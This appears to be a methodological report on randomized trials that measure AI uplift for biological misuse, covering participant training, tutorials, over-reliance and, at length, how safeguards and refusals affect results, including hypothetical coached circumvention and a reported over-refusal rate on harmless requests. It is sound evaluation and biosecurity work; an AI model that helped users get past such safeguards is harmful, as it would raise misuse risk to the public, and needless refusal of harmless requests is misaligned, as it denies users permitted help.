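*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* seems to give the opposite advice. It warns researchers to "avoid bundling AI with other changes" and gives additional training as an example. The arms are meant to differ only in access to AI, so if only the AI arm takes a course, the result also includes any leakage or extra confidence that the course produced.

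The Amazon study shows that a model's effect can be bundled with other effects even without training. One group wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with it on the second. Gupta and colleagues call the improvement "revisionist uplift". But the people who never got the model did not return for a second day, so the improvement combines the effect of the model with that of four more hours and a fresh look at the plan. The researchers reduced this problem by also requiring uplift in a separate comparison between people who started with the model and people who started without it.

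The warning against bundling does not rule out training. Researchers can give both arms the same general course in using AI, as McCaslin and colleagues suggest, and then give only one arm the model. Both arms receive any biology taught in the course, so they still differ only in access to the model. *Principles and Guidelines* also recommends measuring participants' AI literacy before randomisation, which it describes as probably one of the strongest influences on how much AI helps. The interviewees' views on how skilled participants should be are therefore compatible with the guidelines' advice on keeping the arms comparable.

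Gupta and colleagues tried to give their groups similar proportions of people at each level of experience with language models. This helps prevent chance differences between the groups from distorting the comparison, but if all the participants are less skilled than the actor of concern, even a perfectly balanced trial understates the actor's uplift.

METR's post describes whether such trials over- or underestimate real-world effects as an open question, and recommends that policymakers also consider other evidence. That caution is reasonable, but researchers can reduce some of the uncertainty without collecting more data by specifying which actor the result is supposed to describe. As the table of invented actors shows, the direction of the bias depends on that choice. Researchers still need experiments to find out how much success rises with skill.

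### Whether novices are the right people to train

Some critics of novice trials think researchers are training the wrong people. Someone with a background in biology knows what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so experts should benefit from a new model before novices do. By the time a trial shows that novices can succeed, the danger from experts may have been growing for years. Past attackers also often had scientific training. People with graduate degrees led the biological weapons programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory had sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

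Gupta and colleagues defend studying people with little expertise. For most types of weapon, they required at least one relevant college course and excluded anyone with a completed degree in the field. They argue that complete beginners could not act on a model's instructions, while people with more expertise could already plan an attack without it. They add that including experts would inflate the measured uplift. This claim is doubtful, because random assignment would put similar numbers of experts in each arm, and experts who succeed with or without the model would shrink the difference between arms. Their stronger argument is that most safety policies focus on whether a model lets people pose a serious threat when they otherwise could not.

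Novices also far outnumber experts. Suppose one American in a million would try to kill millions of people if given the chance. That makes 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 biology PhDs. To cause as many extra successes among the PhDs, the model would have to add 1,500 times as much to each one's chance of success. This favors studying novices unless the model adds nothing to their chances, in which case even a small benefit to experts matters more.

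The critics are right that a finding of no uplift for novices is weak evidence about experts. They are less persuasive when they treat novices as unimportant, because the two groups pose different risks and a developer needs to know about both. Amazon's limits would also exclude people in between, such as biology graduates stuck on one difficult step, and a trial of novices would not represent them.

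This disagreement is about subject knowledge, so more AI training cannot settle it. If the actor of concern is a biology graduate, researchers should recruit biology graduates. An AI course that made novices perform like biologists would have taught them biology, which is leakage.

### Bracketing the actor with two levels of training

Researchers will rarely know exactly how skilled the actor is, so they can run two AI groups alongside the internet arm, one with light preparation and one with heavy preparation. The light group might get only a login and a brief tour of the interface. The heavy group might get several days of general instruction and practice, followed by a competence check. Researchers then report the two uplifts as a range. If success rates are 20% in the internet arm, 30% in the light group and 45% in the heavy group, the range is 10 to 25 percentage points.

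The actor's true uplift lies in this range if the following conditions hold:

1. The actor is at least as skilled with AI as the light group and no more skilled than the heavy group.
2. Between those two levels, more skill never lowers the chance of success.
3. The light group gets no coaching or leaked subject knowledge, and the heavy preparation does not harm performance in some other way, such as by tiring people out.
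4. Participants otherwise resemble the actor in ways that affect uplift, including subject knowledge, motivation, time, and the models and tools available.

The first condition is the hardest to check because researchers can't test the actor's skill. Two days of lessons may teach participants less than the actor would learn from six months of determined practice, in which case the upper end is too low. Researchers have to justify the amount of training with evidence about what the actor could learn in the time available.

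The second condition could fail. McCaslin and colleagues report that some participants rely on AI too much and forget that they can also use the rest of the internet, and an enthusiastic course might encourage this. A course could also make people too suspicious. In Scale AI and SecureBio's trial, novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, so participants who learn to doubt every answer might do worse. If the heavy group does worse than the light group, researchers should investigate the training before treating the two results as limits.

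Leakage in the heavy group raises the upper end of the range, which makes the range less informative, but it still contains the true value. Leakage in the light group can raise the lower end above the true value, so that the range no longer contains it. Researchers who are unsure whether a piece of guidance counts as coaching should therefore keep it out of the light group.

The conditions apply to true success rates, which a trial only estimates. To allow for chance, researchers can calculate a 95% confidence interval for each uplift, then report the lower limit from the light group and the upper limit from the heavy group. With 75 people in each of the three groups, the range of 10 to 25 points would widen to about −4 to 39. A third group also requires more money and participants. A developer deciding whether to add safeguards needs to know roughly how large the uplift is, although *Measuring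 skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that uplift studies should not seek statistical power at all. A wide range at least shows the developer how uncertain the estimate is.

A developer can sometimes use a range to decide on safeguards without resolving how skilled the actor is. Suppose sampling error is small and the true range is 10 to 25 points. A developer that would add safeguards at 5 points should add them whichever end is closer to the truth, and one that would add them only at 30 points has no reason to do so on this evidence. If the threshold is 15 points, the developer has to work out how skilled the actor is likely to be, or add the safeguards as a precaution.

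## What to teach and what tests of training show

The published misuse trials offer little guidance on what to teach participants. Experiments with law students, programming students, doctors and consultants provide better evidence.

Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had people teach themselves a technical subject, some with a language model and some with traditional resources. Skill at eliciting, filtering and verifying answers predicted who gained from the model, while grades and prior knowledge did not. This correlation does not prove that teaching these skills would help, but they are sensible to include in a tutorial.

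### What a tutorial should cover

The examples below are about a bicycle, because examples from biology could teach participants something about the trial task.

A tutorial can start with what the tools can do. Current chatbots can interpret photographs, read long documents, search the web and write research reports from many sources. Some also work as agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, such as writing a program, running it and fixing the errors. Participants who don't know this waste time doing the work by hand, or struggle to describe something that a photograph would show. They should use every feature at least once during the lesson, because many people in Active Site's AI arm apparently never uploaded an image, even after a lesson on image analysis. They should also learn when a feature is a bad choice. For example, a long research report is a slow way to answer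 a small question at the bench.

The next skill to teach is stating the goal and context, which prevents generic answers. If someone types "my bike chain slips", a model can only list common causes. A better message would explain that the chain is a week old and slips only in the rider's two most-used gears, and that the rider has basic tools and needs the bicycle by Saturday. Those details, with a photograph of the sprockets, point to worn sprockets, on which a new chain often slips.

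Context can also mislead a model if it includes the user's wrong guess. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) studied conversations in which people worked on a ranking problem with a model. When users' errors carried over into the model's replies, both the advice and the users' final answers got worse. Teaching users AI literacy and prompting made the model less likely to repeat their wrong rankings, but some errors still carried over. Participants can at least learn to describe what they see before suggesting a cause.

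Follow-up questions are useful when an answer is correct but the participant can't use it. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed 315 conversations between students and ChatGPT during quizzes. In 66 of them (21%), the student followed correct guidance and still got the answer wrong. Participants can ask what would distinguish two possible causes, ask for a shorter or simpler explanation, or report what happened when they tried the advice. In a trial that lasts for weeks, participants also need to remember what they learn. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that gains in test scores lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them.

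Participants also need to check answers. They can ask a second model the same question in a new conversation, without revealing the first model's answer. But two models can make the same mistake, so it is also worth consulting a source. For example, someone who wants to know whether a chain fits a bicycle can look at the manufacturer's compatibility chart.

A source that the model itself cites offers less protection. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without a model. The model raised their accuracy from 71% to 83%. They also judged whether each cited source supported the model's answer. When the physicians were wrong and the model was right, they switched to its answer 77% of the time if it had a supporting citation and 34% if it did not. But when they were right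 and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer only 35% of the time if the model's answer had a supporting citation, compared with 92% if it did not. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more willing to call its source supportive, so the citations may not explain the whole difference. Still, participants should learn to look for evidence that the model did not choose.

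### When to rely on the model

Teaching people to check a model's answers can make them too suspicious. In the quiz conversations, students ignored correct advice and answered wrongly in 46 cases, and followed incorrect advice in only 13. The difference is partly because the model was rarely wrong, but it shows that ignoring good advice can be the more common mistake.

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and a novice working alone is right 20% of the time. A novice who accepts every answer from the model will score 80%. Now suppose a lesson on hallucinations leads the novice to reject half of the model's wrong answers but also a fifth of its right ones, and to answer those questions alone. The novice then accepts correct answers to 64% of the questions and rejects the model's answers to 26%, getting a fifth of those right. The total is about 69%, so the lesson has lowered the novice's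 score. If the model were right only 30% of the time, the same habits would raise the score from 30% to about 32%.

A tutorial should teach participants which answers to check rather than to doubt everything. They should check an answer if a mistake would waste days of work or if checking takes only a minute. They also need a way to decide what to do when a check is inconclusive. For a novice, the model's answer is often still the best guess.

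Choosing between models matters for a similar reason. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study could sometimes have done better by copying the best model, but they couldn't tell which one it was. Participants can compare all the models on the same practice questions, although a handful of questions reveals only large differences. If one model is right 80% of the time and another 60%, the weaker one will do at least as well on five questions about 36% of the time. Researchers could instead tell participants which model is strongest, which is reasonable if the motivated actor could easily find out, for example from public rankings.

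### Reading, demonstration and practice

The best evidence on training format comes from Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging GenAI policy and practice*. They randomly assigned students in a first-year programming course to one of four ways of learning to write prompts, and analysed results from the 431 who completed every stage. One group read a two-sentence reminder to use AI as a tutor. Another read comics in which a fictional student wrote good prompts. A third built prompts by choosing among ready-made options. The fourth did the same, but also wrote each part in their own words and got automated feedback.

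The researchers scored each prompt on whether it contained six elements, such as the student's level, the problem and limits on what the AI should give away. Before the lesson, students averaged 24% of the maximum score.

| Format | Typical time | Gain immediately afterwards | Gain six weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reminder | 1 minute | 8 points | 6 points |
| Reading worked examples | 3 minutes | 39 points | 15 points |
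| Choosing parts of a prompt | 11 minutes | 45 points | 17 points |
| Choosing and writing, with feedback | 37 minutes | 51 points | 24 points |

Three minutes of reading produced about three-quarters of the immediate gain from 37 minutes of practice, so a one-afternoon trial may need little more than good worked examples. Practice looks more worthwhile for a trial lasting weeks, because the students who wrote their own prompts kept more of what they had learned, though they had still lost about half of their gain after six weeks.

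Some of that drop may come from differences between the tests rather than forgetting. Students took the immediate test at home, where they could use chatbots, and the later one on paper during an exam. The later test also had only one question, about a database topic that the course had not covered.

The scores measure whether students followed the lesson's instructions. Nobody checked whether their prompts got better answers. The four groups did about equally well on the final exam, but they took it without AI, so the results don't show whether the training would help people who can use a model.

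Before the lesson, most students described the problem and their difficulty with it, so a tutorial for similar people can cover these quickly. They almost never told the AI how much they knew. Doing so is worth teaching, especially to novices, because an answer written for someone who knows more will skip steps they need.

None of the formats included a live demonstration. In *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs*, Tran, Marwan and Price (2026) combined demonstrations with practice in a 45-minute lesson. An instructor explained one skill at a time in five-minute segments, and students practised on three problems with automated feedback. The practice problems resembled the test but used different content. For example, students practised selecting words by length and were tested on selecting numbers within a range. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, all four groups still beat their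 earlier scores on the database question, which gives some reason to think that skills carry over to unfamiliar subjects. Neither experiment tested whether practice on an everyday task, such as one involving a bicycle, would help with laboratory work such as growing cells.

### A written sheet and a half-day schedule

Because people forget, participants should be able to keep a one-page sheet at their workspace. Tran and colleagues gave students a template with blanks for the input, the output, how to get from one to the other, and an example. A sheet for a laboratory trial could be more general:

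- Say what you want to achieve, what you have, what you have tried and how much you know.
- Send a photograph or document if it shows the problem better than words.
- If an answer is unclear, ask for simpler steps. If it fails, say what happened.
- Before an expensive step, ask another model in a new conversation and look for an independent source.
- If you are stuck, try a different model before giving up.

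No experiment has isolated the effect of such a sheet. The closest evidence is from Anand and Idan, who gave some participants conceptual maps and found that those participants' results varied less. Even if a sheet did not raise the average, smaller differences between participants would make uplift easier to detect.

The schedule below lasts four hours and uses a bicycle with several faults.

| Start | Activity |
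|---|---|
| 0:00 | Try each tool once, including images, documents, search and an agent |
| 0:25 | Watch an instructor diagnose the slipping chain and catch a wrong answer from the model |
| 0:50 | Diagnose a fault in the brakes, with feedback on prompts and follow-up questions |
| 1:35 | Start a long research report on replacement parts, then take a break |
| 1:50 | Compare the report with quick answers from two models |
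| 2:10 | Judge a mixture of right and wrong answers, with feedback |
| 2:55 | Read the written sheet and take a break |
| 3:10 | Take the competence check |
| 3:50 | Ask questions |

This is as long as Active Site's course, but it ends with a test of whether participants can use what they learned. Researchers who want more preparation can add days of practice on other household problems. If a trial includes safeguards, researchers also need to decide what to tell participants about refused requests.

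### The competence check

A multiple-choice quiz may measure the wrong thing, though it would be easier to run than a practical test. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025) evaluated lessons on using AI systems in a US Navy robotics course. Two cohorts of 13 trainees took the same short quiz before and after each unit. Their quiz scores clearly improved (p = 0.0002 in the second cohort), but neither cohort improved significantly on a broader test of AI literacy. Trainees may have remembered the quiz questions, or learned facts that the broader test did not cover.

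The second cohort also took a test that described realistic situations and asked what to do. Scores on this test tracked performance on some practical tasks more closely than literacy test scores did. For a task in which people collected and labelled images to train a recognition system, the correlation was 0.61 for the situation test and 0.43 for the literacy test, where 1 would be a perfect match. For another task, the literacy test did better (0.51 against 0.39). Only ten people had complete results, so chance could easily explain these differences. The lessons also left out the unit on language models. The study is therefore a reason to distrust quizzes, but only weak evidence that any particular alternative works.

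A quiz can ask whether a chatbot reads photographs, but only a practical test can show whether a participant thinks to take one. For the competence check, researchers could give participants a sewing machine that skips stitches because of a bent needle, the manual as a file, and access to several models. Staff would give no hints. After 20 minutes, participants would get eight saved answers about the machine, four right and four wrong, and another 20 minutes to decide which to accept, using any of the tools. Staff would then look through the transcripts for six things:

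1. The participant sent a usable photograph.
2. The participant gave the model the relevant part of the manual.
3. The participant stated the goal and what they had already tried.
4. The participant asked a follow-up question that tested the diagnosis or reported a result.
5. The participant accepted at least three of the four right answers.
6. The participant rejected at least three of the four wrong answers.

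A reasonable pass mark is five of the six criteria, including both of the last two. A participant who rejects everything or believes everything would fail. One who judged the saved answers by tossing a coin would meet both of the last two only about 10% of the time.

Researchers can adjust these starting numbers by giving the check to people who already have the level of AI skill the trial is meant to represent. If most of them fail, the check is too hard. Participants who fail can practise more and try again on a different machine, since a second attempt at the same fault would mostly test memory. Researchers should record how many people needed another attempt and how many never passed.

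### Whether short training improves results

*Training for Technology* (Chen and Bao, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a short lesson can change the result of a trial. The researchers randomly assigned 164 law students to take an exam without AI, with optional access to a language model, or with optional access after about ten minutes of training. The exam asked students to identify the legal issues in a set of facts. Access without training did not improve their performance. Students with both access and training scored 0.27 grade points higher than those with access alone (p = 0.027), or about a third of a letter grade. Without the trained group, the researchers would have found no benefit from the model.

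Training also raised the share of students who used the model at all, from 26% to 41%. If training helped only by increasing use, the extra 15% of students would have had to gain about 1.8 grade points each to produce the average difference. That seems like a lot for one exam, so training may also have helped students who would have used the model anyway. But the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.51 grade points for that difference, and at the low end, greater use could easily explain the whole effect. Training might do less in a misuse trial whose participants already use the model heavily.

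The results of the 45-minute lesson on prompting for programming are less certain. Tran and colleagues compared it with an equally long lesson on reading code, using data from 55 engineering students. They randomised whole sessions rather than individual students. Students then had to get a model to write programs that turned given inputs into given outputs. Scores rose by 10.8 percentage points after the prompting lesson and by 1.1 points after the code-reading lesson. In the main analysis, the prompting lesson's advantage was about three-quarters of a problem out of eight (95% confidence interval from just below zero to about one and a half problems, p = 0.056). The lesson probably helped, but the data are also compatible with no effect.

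Some of the advantage may have come from familiarity with the test, because only the students in the prompting lesson had practised that kind of problem. The researcher who designed the lesson also taught every session and may have taught one version with more enthusiasm. But learning to read code may have helped the comparison group judge the model's programs, which would make the prompting lesson look less useful than it was.

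Trials with physicians seem to show a much larger benefit from training, but they did not randomise who was trained. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians in internal, family and emergency medicine to work through cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested poor prompting as one possible reason but did not test this.

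A later trial in Pakistan trained all participants first. Its registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), describes a course of at least ten hours on using ChatGPT, prompting and evaluating answers. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that the 58 physicians who finished scored 71.4% with the model and 42.6% without it. The model alone still scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the physicians who used it.

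The trials differed in their models, physicians and cases as well as in training, so training may not account for the whole difference between a benefit of 2 points in the earlier trial and about 28 in the later one. Physicians without AI scored 74% in the earlier trial and 43% in the later one, which left much more room for improvement in the later trial, in Pakistan. That trial measured the effect of AI access on trained physicians, and it would have needed an untrained group with the same access to measure the effect of training.

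How researchers organise the work may matter as well as what they teach. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion.

### When training increases over-reliance

Training can also make people perform worse. In a 2023 experiment, some management consultants worked on a business problem that GPT-4 handled badly. MIT Sloan reports that consultants with GPT-4 were 13 percentage points less likely to make a correct recommendation than those without it, and consultants who also received an overview of how to use GPT-4 were 24 points less likely. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, one of the researchers, said that people would "switch off their brains" and follow the AI's recommendation.

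The overview may have made consultants more confident in the model without helping them notice that the task was unsuitable for it. Tran and colleagues' results show that confidence can grow faster than skill. Students' confidence in their prompting rose significantly more after the prompting lesson than after the lesson on reading code, but it remained uncertain whether their performance also improved more.

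Longer training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations for six cases. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Those physicians scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. Every physician had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

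Results from shorter lessons are mixed. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI-literacy lesson improved how students managed their use of a model in a science task. A 2025 preprint that it cites found that a short lesson did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations.

More training therefore won't always bring the uplift measured in a misuse trial closer to the most a model can offer. If the model gives bad advice about one step of a task, as Active Site's models did about DNA fragments, a lesson that builds trust could lower the AI arm's success rate. Researchers can test for this in a pilot by giving trained and untrained people questions that the model gets right and questions that it gets wrong. They should fix the lesson if it makes participants accept more wrong answers without making them accept more right ones. But if a motivated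 actor would learn from similar guides and become equally overconfident, the estimate of that actor's uplift should include the resulting drop in success.

### How tutorials go out of date

Advice about phrasing prompts goes out of date quickly. In *Educating future engineers about LLMs* (2026), students wrote prompts for an older kind of model and for a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. The instructor explained that the older kind needed step-by-step guidance, while the reasoning model could do well with a concise description of the task. A participant who had learned to spell out every step would waste effort on the newer model.

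Elaborate prompting techniques can even worsen a model's performance. *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance* (Chai and Zomorrodi, 2025) tested two versions of a medical prompting method on three models and 36 clinical cases. The method helped the models choose relevant diagnostic tests, their weakest task, but had mixed and sometimes harmful effects on the other four tasks. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 also handle poorly written prompts better.

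Users' skill may still matter. In the engineering workshop, only 31% of students' prompts got through the second task without a penalty, and 22% got through the third, although both tasks used the reasoning model. Better phrasing might not have helped the rest, but some students did succeed with the same model. A model also can't work out by reasoning alone that a participant's chain is a week old. Supplying information that only the user has will probably stay useful longer than any particular wording.

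Tests go out of date too. Some questions in an existing AI-literacy test assumed that people were better than AI at understanding irony and proving mathematical theorems, so a participant who knew what current models can do would have lost marks. Bogart and colleagues dropped those questions. Researchers should run through the whole tutorial and competence check with the trial's models shortly before the trial starts, and again if they add a new model partway through. The list of features is easier to replace if it is separate from the general advice.

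Training people to use agents may require larger changes. Someone who delegates an hour of work has to describe the finished result, give the agent the right files, and decide when to check its progress. A vague request can waste the hour, and an early mistake can affect everything that follows. These skills matter most for tasks on a computer, such as designing DNA sequences, because an agent can do more of the work there than at a laboratory bench. None of the experiments described here taught people to delegate to agents, so researchers who add such a lesson will have to test it themselves.

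## How to handle refused requests

If a trial leaves a model's safeguards on, some participants will get refusals. A refusal can come from the model itself, which developers train to decline dangerous requests, or from a classifier, a separate program that screens requests and answers and blocks some of them. Someone who stops using the model after one refusal will perform much like a member of the internet arm, even if the model would have answered all their later questions.

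Suppose 20% of people succeed with the internet alone, and 45% succeed with a model that answers everything. In the AI arm, 30% of people give up on the model after a refusal, and another 10% never ask because they expect to be refused. If these people succeed at the same 20% rate as the internet arm, the AI arm's overall success rate is 35%, and the measured uplift is 15 percentage points instead of 25. Whether 15 points is an error depends on the actor of concern, since some attackers would give up too.

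Giving participants harmless tasks does not prevent refusals. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam complied with only 81.5% of harmless requests in safety tests. Beam probably complies more often in everyday use, because these tests concentrate on sensitive subjects, but misuse trials concentrate on such subjects too.

### Requests that participants never make

Participants may censor themselves because they have heard that chatbots won't discuss viruses, worry that a question will get them into trouble, or think that asking it would break the study's rules. Monitoring could make this worse. In the Active Site trial, for example, the researchers collected chat logs and tracked computer use.

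An attacker might also hold back for fear of being reported, so researchers should try to remove only the hesitation that the study itself causes. They can tell participants that the rules allow any question about the assigned task, and explain who will read the logs. A long warning about refusals could convince participants that there is no point in asking.

### Four ways to design the trial

| Design | Question it answers | Main drawback |
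|---|---|---|
| Remove the safeguards | How much could the model help if it answered everything? | Overstates uplift for people whom the released product would refuse |
| Leave them on and give no help | How much does the released product help people who react to refusals as these participants do? | Some may stop only because they think the study requires it |
| Leave them on and let participants persist unaided | How much does it help a determined person with no special skill in dealing with refusals? | Paid volunteers may persist less than an attacker would |
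| Leave them on and include people already experienced with refusals | How much does it help someone who already has that skill? | These people may differ from novices in other ways |

The first design needs no guidance on refusals, but it requires a developer willing to supply such a model, as OpenAI did for the biologists in its GPT-4 trial. Researchers who use this design should tell participants that the model will answer, or some may still censor themselves.

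The second and third designs differ only in whether participants know that they may keep trying. In both, staff should decline to advise on refused requests. Participants could also mistake the general tutorial's advice on what to do when stuck for advice about refusals, so researchers can limit that advice to cases where the model's answers are wrong or unclear.

In the fourth design, researchers should randomly assign the experienced people across both arms and report their results separately. Otherwise, a reader could mistake the experienced people's general research skill for an effect of the model.

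Researchers can also combine designs. Gupta and colleagues list a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts in three arms. The trial used both the ordinary Claude 3 and a version trained only to be helpful. It found no significant uplift but was far too small to measure the effect of safeguards. By the standard calculation, researchers would need roughly 90 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 45% to 25%. Vaccaro and colleagues call for adequately powered, preregistered studies that compare safety measures under conditions like those of real deployment.

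### Why coached success is hard to interpret

Suppose researchers instead taught participants how to get past the safeguards. In a hypothetical trial, 20% of people succeed with only the internet, 25% with a safeguarded model and no help, 40% with a safeguarded model and a coach, and 45% with a model that has no safeguards. The coached uplift is 20 percentage points, but 15 of them appear only when the coach is there. The uplift would rise or fall with the coach's skill, even if the model stayed the same.

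The coached result also can't be used to answer either of the main questions. It overstates what a novice gains working alone, which is 5 points, and understates the most the model could contribute, which is 25. If the coach knows biology, some of the gain may also come from the coach's knowledge rather than the model.

Researchers who are worried about skilled attackers can keep the two measurements apart. They can run the uplift trial without safeguards and have specialists test the safeguards separately, under secure conditions. If q is the probability that the actor gets past the safeguards, then approximately

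uplift = q × (uplift without safeguards) + (1 − q) × (uplift when the safeguards hold).

If q is 25% and the unaided result stands in for uplift when the safeguards hold, the formula gives 0.25 × 25 + 0.75 × 5 = 10 points. It assumes that anyone who gets past the safeguards receives everything the model could offer, which may be too pessimistic. But it does show how much of the estimate depends on the safeguards and how much on the model's knowledge.

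### What the 89.6% figure means

The best-known finding about refusals in an uplift trial comes from Scale AI and SecureBio. Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that 89.6% of participants with models "reported little difficulty" getting dual-use information (information with both legitimate and harmful uses) despite safeguards. Later in the paper, they write that these participants gave "no indication of difficulty", a weaker claim that is closer to what they measured.

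After each task, participants wrote at least a paragraph of reflections. The suggested prompts asked when they had felt stuck and when the model had been unhelpful, misleading or frustrating, but none asked about refusals. A language model then labelled the participants' written responses, using the label "jailbreak difficulty" if someone described struggling with safety filters or refusals. In the AI condition, 10.4% of participants received this label at least once.

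That remainder could include people who got past refusals easily, never encountered one, encountered one but didn't write about it, or avoided questions they expected the model to refuse. Many participants may never have encountered a refusal, because much of the work consisted of benchmark questions. Reflection AI notes that one of the trial's benchmarks, the virology troubleshooting test, leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The red-teamers among the participants may also have found safeguards easier to deal with than ordinary novices would.

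Another label in the same analysis casts doubt on the method. The language model applied "LLM refusal" to 24.7% of people in the AI condition and 22.1% of people in the internet condition, who had no model to refuse them, so the label cannot be a reliable count of refusals. Zhang and colleagues do not define it in their codebook.

When the researchers tested models without human users, two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts on the long virology design task. Refusals may help explain why access to models did not improve participants' scores on that task. The study platform logged everything participants typed to the models, except in Deep Research, so the researchers may be able to check whether participants' requests were refused too.

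Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. The 89.6% figure is weak support for that, and the trial's main result is better evidence. Novices with safeguarded models were still far more accurate than novices without models. The safeguards clearly did not prevent uplift on these questions, but the trial had no group using unsafeguarded models, so its results can't show how much the safeguards reduced uplift.

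### What refusals could remain in Active Site's trial

Hong and colleagues report that the models in Active Site's trial ran without safety classifiers. They do not mention removing refusal training, so the models could still have refused requests. The tasks were harmless and gave little cause for refusal, but a novice's question about producing a virus may sound more alarming than the work is.

The researchers reported no count of refusals. Frequent refusals could partly explain why the AI arm did no better on the core tasks. But refusals were probably rare, because Hong and colleagues attribute participants' trouble with DNA assembly to incorrect answers and mention no refusals. The trial is therefore closer to the design without safeguards and provides little evidence about products with classifiers switched on.

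### What to teach and what to keep private

Researchers should not teach participants how to defeat safeguards. In a trial with 75 people in the AI arm, all 75 would leave with that skill, and any handout could end up online. The scientific benefit would be small, since researchers can measure the model's full contribution by removing the safeguards.

They can safely teach participants what a refusal is and how to report one. A short notice for the design with unaided persistence might read:

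- The model may decline some requests, including harmless ones.
- You may ask anything about your assigned task. A refusal does not mean you have broken a rule.
- After a refusal, you may continue with the model or use other permitted resources.
- Staff cannot advise you on refused requests.
- If you see something that looks dangerous, stop and tell the study's safety contact. Do not share it.

For the design with no help, researchers would leave out the third point. With either design, they can give everyone the notice with the rest of the tutorial, before random assignment. They should also get the developer's permission for participants to persist after a refusal, and ask an ethics board to review the plan. Harmless stand-in tasks are especially important here, because a participant who gets past a refusal should learn nothing dangerous.

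Researchers can publish the notice, the safeguards that were active, the number of refusals and the number of people who gave up. They should not publish transcripts in which someone got past a safeguard, the wording that worked, or details of which subjects a particular model's safeguards covered poorly. They should send these privately to the developer so that it can fix the weakness. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and publishing a statement from that party. Active Site's advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the risks of publishing and authorised publication.

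### Logging refusals and abandoned requests

*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a study of AI biology assistants, calls the refusal rate "too coarse" as a measure. It separates refusals by the model's provider from the effects of filters added later, because a later filter cannot restore an answer the provider withheld. Researchers running a trial need to make the same distinction and to know what the participant did next.

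| What to record | Possible entries |
|---|---|
| Source | Model, provider's classifier, the study's own filter, unknown |
| Type of response | Explicit refusal, change of subject, partial answer, technical fault |
| Stage of the task | The step the participant was working on |
| Next action | Continued with the model, used the internet, left the step |
| Outcome | Whether the participant later completed the step |

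For its biology benchmarks, Reflection AI generally counts only an explicit expression of unwillingness as a refusal, so a wrong or incomplete answer doesn't qualify. This rule is sensible for the main count because it separates refusals from gaps in the model's knowledge. It misses cases in which a model changes the subject, so the table has a separate entry for them. Participants may not notice a deliberately vague or incomplete answer, so a subject expert should review a sample of the conversations.

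Logs don't include questions that participants decided not to ask, so researchers can ask at the end of each session, "Was there anything you wanted to ask the model but didn't? Why?" *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends combining such descriptive answers with numerical data. The answers will be incomplete, especially from people who fear getting into trouble, but they can show whether self-censorship is common.

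Leaving out everyone who gave up after a refusal may bias an estimate of the effect of refusals, because these people may have been weaker to begin with or may have reached a more sensitive step than the others. Benchmarks have a similar problem. Beam scored 37.9% on a set of advanced biology questions and 39.8% when Reflection AI left out the questions Beam refused. The company warns that such adjusted scores may cover different questions for different models.

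A range is safer than a single estimate. Suppose the AI arm has 75 people. Fifteen gave up on the model after a refusal, and 3 of them succeeded anyway. Of the other 60, 27 succeeded, so the overall rate was 40%. If the model had refused nothing, the rate would have been between 40% (no additional successes) and 56% (all 15 succeed), assuming that an answer never makes someone less likely to succeed. If 20% of the internet arm succeeded, uplift without refusals would be between 20 and 36 percentage points. The upper limit would be higher if other participants had held back requests they expected the model to refuse.

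Before the trial, researchers should decide which of these quantities is the main result. Hong and colleagues used a clinical trial framework for handling intercurrent events, which are events during a trial that affect its outcome or interpretation, such as a participant dropping out. The framework also applies to refusals. A "treatment policy" analysis counts everyone's actual result, including people who gave up, and suits questions about the released product. A "hypothetical" analysis estimates what would have happened without refusals. For this estimate, a group randomly assigned to a model without safeguards is much better than a range, because it also accounts for the questions that people with safeguarded models never asked.

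## How participants learn during a trial

Participants keep learning to use a model after their training ends, and in a long trial they may learn more from practice than from the tutorial. The tutorial's effect on the result therefore depends partly on how long the trial lasts.

### A simple learning curve

A learning curve shows how performance changes with practice. People often improve quickly at first and then level off. A simple equation with that shape is

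p(h) = p_max − (p_max − p_0)e^(−h/τ)

Here p(h) is the chance that someone with the model completes a short task after h hours of practice. It starts at p_0 and approaches p_max, the success rate of someone with nothing left to learn about using the model. Every τ (tau) hours of practice closes about 63% of the remaining distance to p_max.

Suppose participants get T hours of training and then work on many short tasks for L hours. Averaging the curve from hour T to hour T + L gives

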